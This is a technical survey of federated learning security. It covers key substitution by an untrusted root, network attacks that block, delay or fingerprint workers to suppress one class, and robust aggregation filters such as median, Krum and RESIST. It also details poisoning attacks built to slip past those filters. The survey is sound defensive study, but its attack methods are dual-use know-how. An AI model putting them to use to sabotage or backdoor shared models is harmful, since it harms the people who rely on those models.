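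It is easy to overlook the need to confirm whose keys the root is relaying. *FedPoP* (2025) describes secure aggregation as having the root, which "collects and distributes public keys", and as secure against a root that tries to learn individual gradients. *EIFL* (2026) aims to protect the model from an untrusted root. Its workers send the root all their public keys, including the ones for checking signatures, and the root sends everyone the list. Each worker then checks that the list is long enough and that the keys are all different. A root could pass both checks with a list of its own keys, so the protection depends on independently confirming whose keys they are.

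*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) makes it harder for the root to substitute keys. The root uses a Merkle tree to combine the hashes of all the public keys into one short value. When it gives a worker someone else's key, it has to prove that the key was on the original list. If all workers have the same short value, the root can't show them different keys, and a worker can discover a substitution by looking up its own entry. The root could still add invented workers to the list. The protocol also requires a worker to have signed acknowledgements from a minimum number of its neighbours before it releases its recovery shares.

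In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), workers sign their messages and compare the lists of participants they receive through several intermediate servers. A difference between the lists reveals an attack. The comparison fails if all the servers give a worker the same false list.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) addresses a root that selects invented workers in a system that also adds privacy noise. Some methods reuse noise from earlier rounds so they need less in total. The root could repeat a round with different groups of workers to work out the old noise and recover raw updates. The proposed defence combines trusted hardware at the root with audits by the workers.

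Widely used frameworks often leave key registration with the root, the party that secure aggregation is supposed to guard against. Flower supports several secure aggregation protocols, including the one from 2017, but the keys that operators register with the root prove workers' identities only to the root, not to other workers. In OpenFL, the organisation that runs the root is usually also the certificate authority, so it could certify workers that it had invented. Attestation on Google's phones likewise gives a phone no information about the other phones in its round.

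A small consortium can solve the problem without new cryptography. Ten hospitals could read the hashes of their keys to each other over the telephone before training starts, which would expose both substituted keys and invented members. A smartphone that joins a thousand unknown devices for a single round can't use this method.

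## What can a network attacker still do when all traffic is encrypted and authenticated?

When traffic is encrypted and authenticated, a network attacker can still see which machines exchange data with the root, when they do so and roughly how much they send. Although he can't read an update or change it unnoticed, he can delay or block it. Severi and colleagues studied an attacker who uses these abilities to try to make the model fail on one class of inputs, such as articles about one subject, while hardly changing its overall accuracy.

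The attack exploits unevenly distributed data. If only a few workers hold examples of a class, the model learns that class mostly from them, so blocking their updates keeps the model from learning it. Finding these workers is the hard part, because every update is encrypted.

### Finding the workers that matter

The attacker needs some examples of the target class and a copy of the model from every round, which he may be able to get by joining as a worker. He then proceeds as follows:

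1. He measures the model's loss on his examples before and after each round. The loss is a measure of error, so a fall means that the model has improved on the target class.
2. He notes which workers took part in the round, which their traffic reveals.
3. He credits the whole change in loss to each of them, because he can't tell who caused it.
4. After enough rounds, he averages each worker's credits and blocks the workers with the highest averages.

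If L(wₜ) is the loss of the broadcast model in round t, a worker's score is the average of L(wₜ) − L(wₜ₊₁) over the rounds in which it took part. Suppose that A is the only one of four workers with examples of the target class, and that two workers take part in each round:

| Round | Workers | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.4 |
| 2 | C and D | −0.1 |
| 3 | A and C | 0.3 |
| 4 | B and D | −0.1 |

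A scores (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35 and B scores (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. C scores 0.1 and D scores −0.1. B and C got some undeserved credit for sharing a round with A, but A still has the highest score.

### How long the attacker has to watch

Severi and colleagues base their estimate on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a set. In one of their examples, k = 15 of the n = 60 workers hold the target class, and the root picks m = 10 workers at random for each round.

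Without encryption, the attacker can test each worker's update separately, so he needs to see each relevant worker only once. When i of them have yet to appear, a round brings m·i/n of them on average, and the wait for the next one is about n/(m·i) rounds. Adding up the waits gives

(60/10) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15) ≈ 20 rounds

Severi and colleagues replace the sum in brackets with the natural logarithm of 15 and get about 16.

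With encryption, the attacker sees only the combined effect of ten updates. The analysis therefore looks for rounds with no relevant workers at all. The model does not improve on the target class in such a round, so the attacker can rule out all ten participants. The probability of such a round is

(45/60) × (44/59) × … × (36/51) ≈ 4.2 percent

or about one round in 24. Severi and colleagues use a simpler formula, (1 − k/n)ᵐ, which gives 5.6 percent, and estimate that ruling out ten workers takes 26 rounds. Even then, 50 suspects remain and only 15 of them, or 30 percent, are relevant. This is hardly better than the 25 percent the attacker would get by choosing blindly.

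Averaging works better than elimination because it uses every round. Rounds that include a given relevant worker average about 3.1 relevant workers, compared with 2.3 for rounds that include a given irrelevant worker. The difference is small, and each worker takes part in only about five of the first 30 rounds, so the ranking contains mistakes. In the text experiments, ten of the 15 highest scorers after 30 rounds held the target class.

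### The effect on accuracy

Severi and colleagues simulated the attack on three tasks: sorting encyclopedia articles into 14 categories (DBPedia), recognising clothing in small pictures (FashionMNIST) and reading handwritten digits (EMNIST). The first two tasks had 60 workers and the third had 100. In the runs below, 15 workers held examples of the target class, which made up at least half of their data. The attacker watched for 30 rounds before blocking anyone. The table gives the final accuracy on the target class, averaged over four runs.

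| Task and choice of workers | None blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked | 15 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, highest scorers | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DBPedia, random workers | 53% | 54% | 47% | 45% |
| FashionMNIST, highest scorers | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% |
| FashionMNIST, random workers | 55% | 53% | 53% | 50% |
| EMNIST, highest scorers | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| EMNIST, random workers | 80% | 82% | 81% | 82% |

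The attack did little damage on EMNIST, partly because the attacker mostly picked the wrong workers. After 30 rounds, fewer than five of the 15 workers he scored highest held the target digit. The digit was also easier to learn from the workers that remained. Even an attacker who knew the relevant workers from the start and blocked five of them throughout only reduced accuracy to 66 percent. On DBPedia, the same advance knowledge did not make the attack more effective than the 6 percent result in the table.

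In a more dramatic example from the paper's introduction, blocking five workers cut accuracy on one class from 87 to 17 percent. That figure is for unencrypted traffic, and it comes from a different DBPedia category and a longer run of 300 rounds. With encryption, accuracy in the same test fell to 22 percent, so encryption made little difference to the damage. When malicious workers also sent boosted false updates, accuracy fell to zero with or without encryption.

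When traffic was encrypted, blocking workers reduced the model's overall accuracy by only about 1 percent on average. A class that makes up one fourteenth of the test data can lose 65 points of accuracy while overall accuracy drops by less than five. Even an operator who notices the poor result for that class may not suspect an attack, because such results can arise naturally. *FedRAW* (2026) describes systems in which workers with rare classes report less often than others, so the model performs poorly on those classes while its overall accuracy looks normal.

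The attacker doesn't need to see every worker. On FashionMNIST, an attacker who watched 20 of the 60 workers still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44 percent of its original value. The attack worked better when the simulation made relevant workers more likely to be among those 20.

### Would it work outside a simulation?

The experiments used small models and concentrated each target class in a minority of workers. A large model that had already learned the class from public data would probably lose less accuracy on it. The method also requires the attacker to do things that many real systems would hinder.

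In the simulated system, the root sends every new model to all the workers, whereas Google's system sends it only to the phones selected for the round. An attacker needs the models from two successive rounds to measure a change. If the root in the group of 60 sent each model only to the selected workers, an attacker with one worker would get two successive models only about once in 36 rounds. He would need several workers to measure changes regularly.

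The method also requires workers to take part in many rounds, but not all of them. Phones rarely return to the same task, so an attacker could not build up scores for them. Kairouz and colleagues note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that most members of a consortium, such as a group of hospitals, take part in every round. If all of them do, they all get the same score and the attacker cannot rank them. The attacker would instead have to block different hospitals in turn and watch what happens to the model.

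An attacker targeting phones might not need the ranking. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government or company that controls a regional network could suppress a minority language in a next-word prediction model. Such an attacker could block traffic from the region where people speak the language.

More recent experiments support the claim that selective absences do damage, but they do not repeat the identification step. Sabo and colleagues disconnected two to eight of ten small computers during four rounds of training on CIFAR-10. Final accuracy fell from 57.0 to 49.8 percent when the workers had similar data, and from 55.4 to 39.6 percent when some workers had far more images of certain classes than others did.

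In another run, Sabo and colleagues removed two workers chosen because one held 56 percent of all the pictures of one class and the other held 68 percent of another. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, but training took seven rounds instead of four to reach about 50 percent. They describe the damage as specific to those classes but don't give the accuracy for each class, and they list repeated trials as future work.

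In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a group of 100 workers and excluded 25 that had pictures of trucks, and the model became poor at recognising trucks. Their attacker controls the computer that runs the root, so he can restart a round with different workers and compare the results. This is much easier than inferring the workers' data from outside.

### Sampling useful workers more often

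Severi and colleagues also turned the attacker's method into a defence. The root scores the workers on its own examples of the class it wants to protect and selects the highest scorers more often, so that relevant workers the attacker missed can make up for the ones he blocked. For example, if the root doubles the chance of selection for 15 of 60 workers, those 15 fill about five of the ten places in a round instead of 2.5, and the chance for each of the others falls by a third.

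In the DBPedia test where the encrypted attack cut accuracy from 87 to 22 percent, this defence raised it to 97 percent. That is higher than the accuracy without an attack because the class had too few workers to begin with. The root has an advantage over the attacker because it can normally test each update separately.

Secure aggregation takes away this advantage because the root sees only sums of updates. On another DBPedia category, the defence raised accuracy from 12 to 84 percent when the root saw each update, and to 81 percent when it saw only sums. The loss was greater on EMNIST, where the defence raised accuracy from 52 to 76 percent with separate updates but only to 67 percent with sums. In that test, nine workers were relevant, and the attacker blocked six of them if it had identified them correctly.

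This defence requires the root to know which class needs protection and to have examples of it, which may be difficult if the data are private. The root also needs workers that take part repeatedly and the freedom to choose among them. If the attacker blocks every worker with the target class, the root has none left to favour. Favouring useful workers also lets a malicious worker gain influence by sending helpful updates until the root selects it more often. When the attacker also sent boosted false updates, the defence failed without a limit on the size of updates.

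### Jamming and diverted routes

TLS keeps updates secret, but an attacker can still block them at several points. He has to be near the worker or the root to jam a wireless connection, so he would struggle to reach workers spread over a country. If he compromises a router, he may be able to block many workers at once. He can hijack BGP routes from far away, but he usually has to divert a block of at least 256 addresses. He can then discard one worker's packets and forward the rest.

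Encrypting updates also doesn't protect the radio link that carries them, so Sabo and colleagues could disconnect workers with forged Wi-Fi messages. An optional Wi-Fi feature that authenticates such messages was off in their test. It would have stopped the forged messages, but not an attacker who drowns out the signal with noise.

Blocking the broadcast model can do more harm than blocking an update. Shi and Sagduyu (2022), in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, simulated ten radio sensors that learned to distinguish two kinds of signal. When the attacker blocked one sensor's updates, accuracy fell from 94.4 to 84.8 percent in the worst case. When the attacker instead blocked the broadcast model from reaching one sensor, accuracy fell as low as 63.1 percent. That sensor kept training its own outdated model, and the root kept averaging the result with the other sensors'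 models.

The best target for an attack on updates was the sensor whose own model was least accurate, probably because it held unusual data. For an attack on the broadcast model, the best target was the sensor whose own model was most accurate.

The model hash in a well-formed signed update would let the root reject updates based on an outdated model, which would prevent much of the damage. The root would then lose that sensor's contribution, as if the attacker had blocked the update. Blocking updates from the sensor in the 63.1 percent case left the accuracy at 93.6 percent.

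Workers that exchange models without a root depend on the connections among them. *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2023) proposes jamming the smallest set of links that splits the network into groups that cannot share what they learn. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) simulated an attacker who cut off the best-performing vehicles first. The average accuracy of the vehicles' models fell from 80 percent with all connections working to 68 percent with every connection cut, and the lowest accuracy fell from 70 percent to 47 percent.

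### Delay and reduced bandwidth

Slowing a connection is harder to notice than cutting it. The effect of a delay depends on whether the root waits for late workers. In synchronous training, the root waits for all the workers it selected, while in asynchronous training it changes the model whenever an update arrives.

In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) jammed single workers in a small group connected by a 5G mobile network. In synchronous training of an image model, the affected rounds took 243 seconds on average instead of 44, and total training time rose by 152 percent. Final accuracy was 89.4 percent, about the same as the 89.2 percent without jamming.

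Asynchronous training kept going but used fewer and older updates. Long periods of jamming raised the image model's loss sharply. In a test with another kind of model, the loss kept rising for about 15 updates after a short burst of jamming ended, but accuracy eventually recovered almost completely.

An attacker can also hold back encrypted messages and release them later. A synchronous root can reject them by their round number. An asynchronous root accepts somewhat outdated updates by design, so it needs a limit on their age.

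Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe the same choice for workers that are slow for ordinary reasons: waiting delays training, and ignoring them can make the model less accurate. They suggest giving less weight to workers that are repeatedly late, or removing them. This saves time if the worker is at fault, but if an attacker is causing the delay, the root helps the attacker by excluding an honest worker.

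### What encrypted traffic reveals

Severi's attacker has to know which workers take part in each round, and encryption does not hide this. A selected worker receives a large download, exchanges little traffic while it trains, and then sends a large upload. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) warns that the size and timing of updates can show which devices are active.

The same pattern can reveal what kind of model the workers are training. Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic and used it to distinguish convolutional networks, often used for images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. Their classifier scored at least 0.98 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, provided it was trained on the same types of model it was tested on.

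Knowing whether a model was convolutional or recurrent helped the attacker decide how much bandwidth to take away. When the attacker deprived one worker of two-thirds of the bandwidth it needed in synchronous training, the convolutional model took 109 percent longer to reach its target accuracy, and the recurrent model took 20 percent longer. When the attacker mistook a convolutional model for a recurrent one and took away too little bandwidth, the delay was only 0.1 percent.

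5G encrypts traffic over the air, which hides individual packets, but the base station's announcements of how much data each device may send or receive are unencrypted. In *FLINT*, Shuvo and colleagues used five minutes of these announcements to distinguish three families of models with a score of 0.93. However, their classifier misclassified 89 percent of unfamiliar traffic as one of the three families, so an attacker in a busy area would get many false alarms.

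Workers can pad their updates to a fixed size, but the timing still reveals information. In the 5G test, the attacker correctly identified 80 percent of the padded samples, and padding increased traffic by 14 to 89 percent. To hide who takes part, workers that the root did not select would have to send dummy updates at plausible times. The group of 60 would then send 60 uploads per round instead of ten. The attacker would have to credit every change in loss to all 60 workers, so it could not rank them.

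### Noticing a missing message and replacing it

A root that authenticates its workers can detect which invited workers have not replied, but it cannot determine why. If an attacker blocks five of 60 workers, about 8 percent of the updates go missing. That is within the normal dropout rate for Google's phones, so the number of replies would look ordinary.

Individual workers' records are more informative. If each worker independently misses 8 percent of its rounds, the chance that a particular worker misses five in a row is about three in a million. A small consortium could notice such a run and call the hospital concerned. Unusual absences are much harder to detect when the workers are phones. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) uses a real record of phone activity in which only about 10 to 22 percent of phones were available at a time. A phone that is absent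 80 percent of the time would miss five rounds in a row about a third of the time.

The root can detect that an update is missing, but it cannot calculate that update without the worker's examples. A signature only lets it verify an update that arrives. The worker can send the missing update again, preferably through another network, but this helps only if the attacker doesn't control that path too.

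Wu and colleagues let several servers compare which updates they received, so that one server's operator can't pretend an update never came. They designed this to guard against dishonest operators. It could also help if an attacker cuts the path to one server, but not if the attacker cuts the worker's own connection.

Otherwise the root has to estimate what is missing. Some systems store each worker's last update and reuse it. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) objects that this takes memory proportional to the number of workers times the model size. For Google's keyboard model, with 5.6 megabytes per update and 1.5 million users, that would be about 8.4 terabytes. Reusing updates also requires the root to see them individually, which secure aggregation prevents. *MimiC* (2024) instead uses earlier updates to adjust the ones that arrive, approximating the result with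 every worker present.

Recruiting more workers helps only if they have the right data. In simulations where workers' data affected whether they dropped out, *FLOSS* (2025) found that adding workers did not improve accuracy unless the root corrected for those that dropped out. The root can do this by giving more weight to similar workers that still report. For example, if half of the workers with a rare class get through, the root could count each of those twice.

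*Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks* proves that simple variants of averaging still converge when an attacker keeps choosing new workers to silence, even if the root doesn't know what fraction of them is silenced. But training can converge to a model that has never learned one of the classes. If the attacker starts blocking every worker that has data for that class in the first round, the root has no updates from those workers to reuse or reweight. It would have to find new workers with such data, as Severi and colleagues suggest, and reach them through a network that the attacker doesn't control.

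## Can false updates be filtered out without knowing who altered them?

A root that cannot verify where an update came from can still compare the update with the others. If nine workers report a change of about +0.1 to a weight and the tenth reports −10.9, the root can ignore the tenth without finding out whether the worker sent a false update or someone altered its message. Robust aggregation builds on this idea by replacing the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of a few false updates.

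### Altered channels and malicious workers

If n workers report to a root and k of them are malicious, the root receives n − k honest updates and k that may contain anything. The same is true if all the workers are honest but an attacker alters k channels. A rule that uses only one round's numbers cannot distinguish the two cases, so a guarantee against k malicious workers also holds against k altered channels, or a mixture that adds up to k. A worker that receives a falsified broadcast model also counts toward k, because training honestly on the wrong model produces a wrong update.

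A man in the middle may move between channels from round to round, while a malicious worker usually remains the same machine. This matters for defences that keep records of workers' past updates. FLDetector, for instance, looks for workers whose updates do not fit their own history, according to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). If the attacker keeps moving, such a defence can flag honest workers whose messages were altered.

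*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) presents a method for defending against attackers whose identities change during training. It learns almost as fast as methods for fixed attackers if the number of changes grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, or roughly 100 changes in 10,000 rounds.

The attacker's position on the network also affects k. Someone near one hospital can alter one channel, but someone on the root's own internet connection can alter all of them, which leaves the root with no honest updates to compare.

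### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and clipping

Long before machine learning, statisticians used medians and trimmed means to keep a few bad measurements from distorting a result. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed both for distributed training in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). For each weight separately, the root either takes the middle value that the workers report, or removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

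The trimmed mean also works without a root. Suppose a worker holds the value 1.0 for a weight and receives 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and an altered 100 from its neighbours. The plain mean of all six values is 17.5. If the worker removes the highest and lowest received values and averages the other three with its own, it gets

(1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 4 = 1.075

The mean of the five honest values is 1.04, so the error is small. The attacker also gains nothing by sending a more extreme number. Whatever he sends in place of the 100, the result stays between 1.0 and 1.075.

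Some error is unavoidable. Suppose that n workers each hold s examples from the same population and a share α of the workers is malicious. Leaving out constants and the size of the model, Yin and colleagues showed that even the best rule has an error of about

α/√s + 1/√(ns)

With 1,000 workers, 100 examples each and 10 percent of the workers malicious, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.003. If the malicious share stays the same, adding workers reduces only the second term, and reducing the first requires more data per worker.

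Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares complete updates. The root assumes that at most f of them are false and gives each update a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ. The root keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With the six values above and f = 1, each score is the sum of three squared distances. The value 1.0 scores 0.02 and the altered 100 scores more than 29,000, so Krum selects 1.0. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, and Bulyan combines this kind of selection with trimming.

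Norm clipping shortens any update that exceeds a length limit, without changing its direction. If the limit is 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping came from ordinary training, where it stops an occasional huge gradient from ruining the model. A related rule, norm-based screening, discards the longest updates instead of shortening them. *Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combines screening with a training method for models that will face different data after training.

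Clipping does not need an estimate of how many updates are false. It is also the easiest of these rules to combine with secure aggregation, because proofs like those in *Armadillo* can enforce a similar limit. But a false update that is short enough passes through unchanged.

### How RESIST filters altered messages

*RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studies altered channels rather than the malicious workers that most research on robust aggregation assumes. It considers a network without a root in which every worker is honest. In each time slot, an attacker may replace up to b of the messages arriving at each worker with any values, and may choose different channels in the next slot.

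A defence that treated every channel ever attacked as permanently bad would soon run out of usable channels. If a worker has ten neighbours and the attacker alters a different incoming channel in each slot, the attacker will have altered all ten after ten slots, even though nine of the ten messages in each slot were genuine. Fang and colleagues claim only that their method does not require the attacker to stay on the same channels, not that moving attacks do more damage than the worst fixed one.

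RESIST works in blocks of J slots:

1. In each of the first J − 1 slots, every worker sends its model to its neighbours.
2. For each weight, the receiving worker removes the b highest and b lowest values it received and averages the rest with its own value.
3. In the last slot, every worker takes one gradient step on its own data.

With J = 6, for example, workers exchange and filter models five times before each gradient step. The man in the middle cannot interfere with the gradient step because it involves no messages. Workers never remove their own value, which did not cross a channel.

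The filter does not have to catch every false value. Any altered value that survives lies between two honest ones, because at most b of the received values are false, so the worker must have removed at least one honest value at or above it and one at or below it. If the attacker in the earlier example sends 1.05 instead of 100, the value is halfway between the honest values 0.9 and 1.2, and the worker gets the same result as if it had counted each of those at half weight. The attacker can change how much each honest neighbour counts but cannot pull the average outside the range of honest values.

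For each weight, the filter ignores 2b of the messages each worker receives, so it helps only if enough information still gets through. Fang and colleagues therefore require that at least two workers can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries, no matter which 2b incoming channels are removed at each worker.

The filter can split the network even when every worker has many neighbours. Suppose 50 workers form two groups of 25, and each worker hears from all 24 others in its group but only two workers in the other group. With b = 1, the filter could remove those two messages at every worker. The groups would then learn separately, even though each worker has 26 neighbours.

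### What the theorems guarantee

RESIST's guarantees depend on how similar the workers' data are. For models whose error has a single lowest point, such as a suitably regularised linear classifier, RESIST converges to the exact solution if all workers have the same error function. If their data differ, it gets only within a certain distance of the solution, and this gap grows with the disagreement between their gradients. Smaller gradient steps bring the workers' models closer together but do not remove the gap, because filtering and attacks still make some workers' data count more than others'.

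A neural network's loss function usually has many low points. Fang and colleagues prove that training such a network approaches a point where the gradient is small, again with a remaining error if the workers' data differ.

They also study how well the model will work on new examples when all the workers draw data from the same population. With M workers and N examples each, the error due to limited data shrinks at a rate between 1/√N, the rate for a worker learning alone, and 1/√(MN), the rate if all the data were pooled. With 50 workers, the error is about seven times smaller at the better rate than at the worse one. The attack determines where in this range the rate falls, so in the worst case the theory doesn't guarantee any benefit from collaborating.

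No practical run meets the theorems' condition that J exceed the number of ways to remove 2b incoming channels from every worker. With 50 workers, 25 neighbours each and b = 1, there are 300 ways per worker and 300⁵⁰ in total, or more than 10¹²³. Fang and colleagues call the bound conservative and use values of J from 2 to 51. The theorems also assume that the weights stay within a fixed range during training. The theorems explain why the method can work, but only the experiments show how well it works at realistic settings.

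### The RESIST experiments

Most tests used 50 workers, with a 50 percent chance of a channel between any two, so there were about 600 channels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a linear classifier reached 88.16 percent accuracy with plain averaging and no attack. Altering a single channel made accuracy fall sharply.

RESIST lost much less accuracy. Its accuracy fell by about 1.1 percentage points when Fang and colleagues raised both b and the number of altered channels from 2 to 8, although they also used a denser network for the higher setting. With b = 4, accuracy was about 0.7 points lower with four altered channels than with none.

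On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 59.24 percent accuracy without an attack and again failed when one channel was altered. Fang and colleagues tried four attacks on RESIST: random numbers, reversed signs, models trained on shuffled labels, and zeros. Raising b from 2 to 4 lowered accuracy by less than one point for each attack. The choice of attack mattered more, changing accuracy by up to about six points. Reversed signs and zeros tended to do more damage than random numbers, probably because many weights in a neural network are close to zero, so these false values do not stand out.

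The choice of filtering rule also affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the median did about as well as the trimmed mean but Krum was noticeably less accurate. In another MNIST test, each worker had examples of only one digit. Accuracy fell by about 1 percent with two altered channels and 3 percent with four.

The attack in these experiments is much weaker than the one in the theory. With b = 4 and 50 workers, the theory allows 200 altered messages per slot, on channels that may change from slot to slot. The experiments altered only four channels in the whole network, fewer than 1 percent, and kept the same four throughout the run. Most workers received no false messages directly. The experiments show that plain averaging is fragile and that RESIST can handle a few bad channels, but they do not test an attacker that changes channels or one that alters b channels at every worker.

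### Malicious workers as a special case

RESIST can also handle malicious workers if each is treated as an honest worker whose outgoing channels are always altered. With at most b malicious workers, no honest worker receives more than b false messages per slot. The filter then makes the honest workers' models depend only on each other, and the same theorems apply to them.

In a network without a root, altered channels cannot simply be treated as malicious workers. Suppose an attacker alters one outgoing channel from each worker in a network of 50. Treating these workers as malicious would make the whole network malicious, although every worker still sends genuine messages to its other neighbours. With a root, each worker has only one channel for its updates, so an altered channel is equivalent to a malicious worker in any given round.

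The two attacks also differ in what data the workers can still learn from. A malicious worker may never contribute its real examples, so the honest workers can only aim for the best model on their own data. When someone alters a channel, the sender can still use its other neighbours to pass on what it learned from its examples. Fang and colleagues say this is why accuracy fell less in their one-digit test than in an earlier test with malicious workers, where it fell by about 8 percent.

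### False updates that look normal

Filters work best against false updates that differ greatly from honest ones, but an attacker can choose values close to the honest ones. Suppose seven honest workers report changes of 0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.21 to a weight, which average 0.10. Three malicious workers want to keep the weight from increasing. The table shows the combined change if they all send −10 and if they all send 0.

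| Rule | Three workers send −10 | Three workers send 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.93 | 0.070 |
| Median | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Trimmed mean, removing three from each end | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Krum, with f = 3 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Clipping at 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.069 |

Every filter is far better than the plain mean when the malicious workers send −10. When they send 0, which is also what one honest worker reported, every filter does worse than the plain mean, some slightly and some by a lot. Krum does worst because it favors updates that are close to others, so the identical zeros lead it to select 0 and the weight does not move.

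*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to show how effective such attacks can be. In one experiment, one malicious worker out of ten tried to make the shared model label a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It trained its update for this goal, then multiplied the update by ten to cancel the division by ten in the averaging step. After three rounds, the model was highly confident in the wrong label but still classified other pictures well.

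The root could have caught this attack by testing each update on its own examples or comparing the distances between updates. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore made passing both checks part of the malicious worker's training goal. By alternating between training for the false label and training to look normal, the worker avoided detection in almost all rounds. They also report that targeted poisoning succeeded when the root used Krum or the median.

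Two attacks from 2019 generalized the idea. In *A Little Is Enough*, malicious workers keep their false updates within the ordinary variation between workers. *Fall of Empires* introduced inner product manipulation, in which malicious workers push the combined update away from the direction that reduces the error, which they can do by sending small updates that point the opposite way. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list Krum as vulnerable to both attacks.

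Treating each weight separately creates another weakness, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out, because a change can be tiny for every weight but large in total. In Google's keyboard model, which has 1.4 million weights, shifting every weight by 0.001 produces an update of length 1.2, because the length grows with the square root of the number of weights.

Recent attacks exploit these weaknesses more effectively. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the root's previous update to estimate the region of updates a filter will accept. Malicious workers choose updates inside that region but away from its centre, then reverse the signs of some values. They keep the bias similar from round to round so that small shifts add up.

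Zhao and colleagues tested their attack and six older ones on plain averaging and 12 defences. The root sampled 10 percent of 1,000 workers in each of 2,000 rounds. The table gives the model's error rate for six of these methods. Random guessing would be wrong 90 percent of the time.

| Method | MNIST, new attack | CIFAR-10, new attack | CIFAR-10, worst of the seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72% | 90% | 90% |
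| Multi-Krum | 14% | 46% | 90% |
| Median | 38% | 84% | 84% |
| Trimmed mean | 69% | 90% | 90% |
| FLAME | 2% | 18% | 77% |
| RoseAgg | 2% | 20% | 44% |

FLAME selects similar updates and uses clipping and added noise, while RoseAgg weakens suspicious updates. Both resisted the new attack fairly well, but an older attack defeated FLAME on CIFAR-10, and none of the 12 defences kept the error below 40 percent against all seven attacks. A filter chosen because it stopped an earlier attack may therefore fail against another. The results are harder to apply to a particular system because Zhao and colleagues say only that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices.

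### Honest workers with unusual data

Most guarantees for robust aggregation assume that honest updates lie close together. If ten hospitals train a model and only one treats children, its update may look like an attack. A trimmed mean can discard its values for the weights that matter most for children, and Krum will probably select another hospital's update. Even without an attacker, this has much the same effect as in the experiments of Severi and colleagues, where a network attacker blocked the few workers with examples of one class.

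Loosening the filter to accept unusual workers also makes it easier for false updates to pass. *GuardFed* (2025) notes that defences that rely on updates being similar become much weaker when workers' data differ, especially against attacks that adapt to the defence. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), Krum and Bulyan failed to stop targeted attacks even when the workers had similar data, and did worse when the data differed. That paper promotes a competing defence, so its comparison calls for some caution.

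*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reported better results for Krum, which cut the success rate of a backdoor by a factor of about 15. Krum was also the only rule tested that withstood two coordinated attackers among four workers, which is more attackers than its theory allows. Its results against other attacks varied a lot between runs. The best filter evidently depends on the task, the number of workers and the attack, so operators need to test filters on data like their own.

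### Guessing the number of attackers

The trimmed mean and Krum also need an estimate of how many updates may be false. *PoCQ* (2026) gave both rules the true number in its experiments, but a real operator would not know it.

Guessing too low can make the filter useless. Suppose the worker in the first example receives 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and two altered values of 100. If it removes only one value from each end, one 100 remains and the average is 25.8. If the guess is too high, the worker discards honest values unnecessarily. With five neighbours and b = 2, it keeps only one received value for each weight.

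In small groups, there may be no good number of values to remove. With four workers, removing one value from each end and averaging the other two gives the median. If two honest workers send 1.0 and 1.1 and two attackers send 100, both rules return 50.55. In the aircraft study, neither rule did better than plain averaging in this situation.

Filtering also has limits in larger groups. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested the Multi-Krum defence with workers that added privacy noise to their updates. On two simple image collections, attackers had to control 20 to 25 percent of the workers to do significant damage. The defence was weaker on harder tasks.

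Dorfman and colleagues adapt the size of the training steps so that they don't need to know the share of malicious workers. FLTrust compares each update with one that the root computes from a small, clean dataset. It depends less on an honest majority, but the root needs representative data, and federated learning is often used to avoid collecting such data.

### When is filtering worth using alongside signatures?

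Signatures are the better defence against altered messages if the machines have each other's genuine keys. In the first example, the worker would reject the altered value of 100 and average the five honest values to get 1.04. The check would work even if an attacker altered four of the five incoming messages, since the worker checks each one separately. Checking signatures also does not discard honest updates for being unusual or require anyone to guess b.

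Signatures work over channels that an attacker can read and alter. A lack of secure channels is therefore not a good reason to avoid them, though Fang and colleagues argue that it makes some defences based on secret keys unsuitable. The harder problem is giving every machine the right keys, for example in a network of cheap sensors from different manufacturers. If that is impossible, filtering is a reasonable fallback. But workers must still be able to tell their incoming channels apart, or an attacker could invent enough neighbours to exceed b.

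Even when workers sign their updates, filtering is still useful against malicious workers and attackers with stolen keys. It can also catch honest workers' mistakes, such as a software bug that produces huge values. Signatures make the filter more reliable, because an attacker who controls only the network can no longer increase the number of false updates.

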